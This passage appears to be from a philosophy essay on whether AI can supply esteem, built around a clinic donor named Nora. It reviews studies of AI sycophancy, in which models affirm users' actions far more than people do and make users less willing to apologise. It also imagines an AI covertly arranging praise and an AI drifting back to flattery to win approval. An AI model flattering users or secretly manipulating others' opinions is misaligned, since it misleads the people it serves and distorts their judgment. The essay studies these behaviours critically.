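In the chapter version of *States that are essentially by-products*, Elster considers whether technology could indirectly bring about states that we can't reach by trying. For example, a person who can't fall asleep by trying can take a pill. An AI might seem to do the same for esteem, since it could work on Nora's reputation while she thought only about her patients.

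But Brennan and Pettit argue that nobody can give esteem at will, because thinking well of someone is an involuntary response to how that person seems. If a neighbour offered to admire Nora for a fee, she would know that he was selling only compliments. An AI that paid or pressed the neighbours to thank her would have the same problem. If it hid the arrangement from her, she would be in the position of the deceived businessman.

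Arranged praise would also make earned praise less informative. Suppose half the projects in the town are good, and residents thank the organizers of eight in ten good projects and one in ten bad ones. If they thank Nora, her project has an eight in nine chance of being good. But if an AI gets residents to thank every organizer so that everyone feels appreciated, Nora learns nothing about her project from being thanked, and the chance is back to one in two. People who are unsure of their own merit would lose the most.

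An AI can more safely help with what Brennan and Pettit call esteem-services, which are things people can choose to give, such as attention and favourable testimony. For example, it could tell the town who paid for the clinic. It would have to report unflattering facts about the donor by the same rule, or it would be choosing what the neighbours thought of her.

Even an accurate announcement could backfire if the town suspected Nora had asked for it. The AI could reduce this risk by routinely publishing a record of every donation, so that people couldn't infer her motives from seeing her name on the list. Donors who wanted to stay anonymous could ask the AI to leave them out.

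### Flattering machines

An AI could also do the praising itself instead of arranging human praise. Chatbots already praise people far too readily, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models between March and August 2025. The version published in *Science* the next year (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51 per cent of 2,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, although the forum had judged against the writer in every case. One writer had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable", while the most popular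 human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home.

Companies have since replaced many of these models, so the rates may not apply to current ones. The effects on users are more relevant to Nora. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI instructed to approve or disapprove of their actions. On a seven-point scale, people with the approving AI rated themselves about 1 point more in the right than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the AI's answers as better and were more willing to use it again.

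Because the other AI disapproved, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism, but people's view of their own conduct did depend on which AI they got. In another experiment, with 801 people, researchers attributed the same written replies either to a person or to an AI. Participants trusted the supposed person more, but approval changed their view of their own conduct about as much in either case. People may value praise less when they know it comes from a machine, but be no less influenced by it.

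Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering AI with a neutral one. People said they wanted validation and recognition of their strengths more from those close to them than from an AI, but the flattering AI provided much more of both than the neutral one. In a three-week study with 1,364 participants, those who talked to the flattering AI became less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent no less time with others, and did not come to rate themselves significantly higher than the average person. The effect on satisfaction was small and might differ over a longer period.

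When 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without being told which was which, 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. Their choice is weak evidence of what they would want on reflection, since Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may lose their taste for flattery once they recognise it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes some ChatGPT users who found its compliments irritating and thought they made its answers less credible.

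### A person content with machine admiration

Imagine the town still credits the mayor with the clinic, and Nora has stopped minding. Every evening a chatbot tells her how generous she is. She knows it would say this to anyone, but the praise is enough for her.

Nora still wants praise, but she now has a supply that never runs out and no longer needs anything from the town. This might look like progress on the removal view, but that view's best argument was that wanting praise distorts people's judgment, and the experiments suggest that flattery does too. If the nurses complained about how Nora treated them, the chatbot would make her less likely to apologise.

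On the conditional view, the chatbot gives Nora nothing that an extrapolation should protect. She wanted praise for what she did, and although she did pay for the clinic, the chatbot would have said the same if she had not. Smith's ranking of merit above praise adds a stronger objection, because flattery that makes her less willing to correct her faults reduces her merit. She may still enjoy the chatbot as she enjoys a television programme, and the conditional view gives an AI no reason to take it away against her will.

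On the esteem view, it matters whether anyone thinks well of Nora. Unlike the deceived businessman, she isn't mistaken about her situation, but she still lacks the good opinion that he lacked. The flattering AI in Cheng's live experiment shows why, because the researchers had instructed it to treat whatever users had done as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". On Brennan and Pettit's account, approval that someone can produce by instruction is not esteem. A defender of the esteem view should therefore want Nora to have her neighbours' good opinion, even though she no longer misses it.

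### If the machine meant it

A better AI might examine the clinic's records and tell Nora that her new appointment system had halved the waiting time. It would also have told her if the waiting time had doubled. Such praise is accurate and depends on what she did, so it could be better evidence of merit than the thanks of neighbours who have never seen the records. Smith's uncertain poet would have good reason to want such a judge, if one could exist for poetry.

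An accurate AI could also make attention less scarce, because it could give it to everyone. It could tell each person something true that they had done well, or compare their work with what they had done before, though it could not tell everyone that they were above average. Ann could learn that her two hours a month had kept the clinic open on Saturdays, which is true however many hours Cara gives.

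People may not welcome a judge this honest. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with several versions of an AI. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.78 points lower than the ordinary one on respect and 0.52 points lower on trust. An AI that depended on its users' approval would have a reason to go back to flattering them.

Whether accurate machine praise amounts to esteem depends on whether the machine thinks well of the person it praises. A thermometer responds accurately to a fever without caring about the patient. If an AI's praise is like a thermometer reading, Nora can learn from it that she deserves admiration, but nobody is admiring her. If the AI does think well of her, and nobody can order it to, its esteem seems to meet Brennan and Pettit's conditions as well as a neighbour's would. No one yet has a reliable way to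 tell which is true of a given AI system.

On the removal view, Nora could accept this better kind of praise as information, since she needs to know whether the clinic is working even if she has no wish for applause. On the conditional view, it could count as deserved praise if she wanted a competent judge's opinion. On the esteem view, it would count only if the machine really held her in esteem. But none of this would satisfy a wish for her town's good opinion, because the AI is not one of her neighbours. For that, the AI would have to show them the records and let them make up their own minds.
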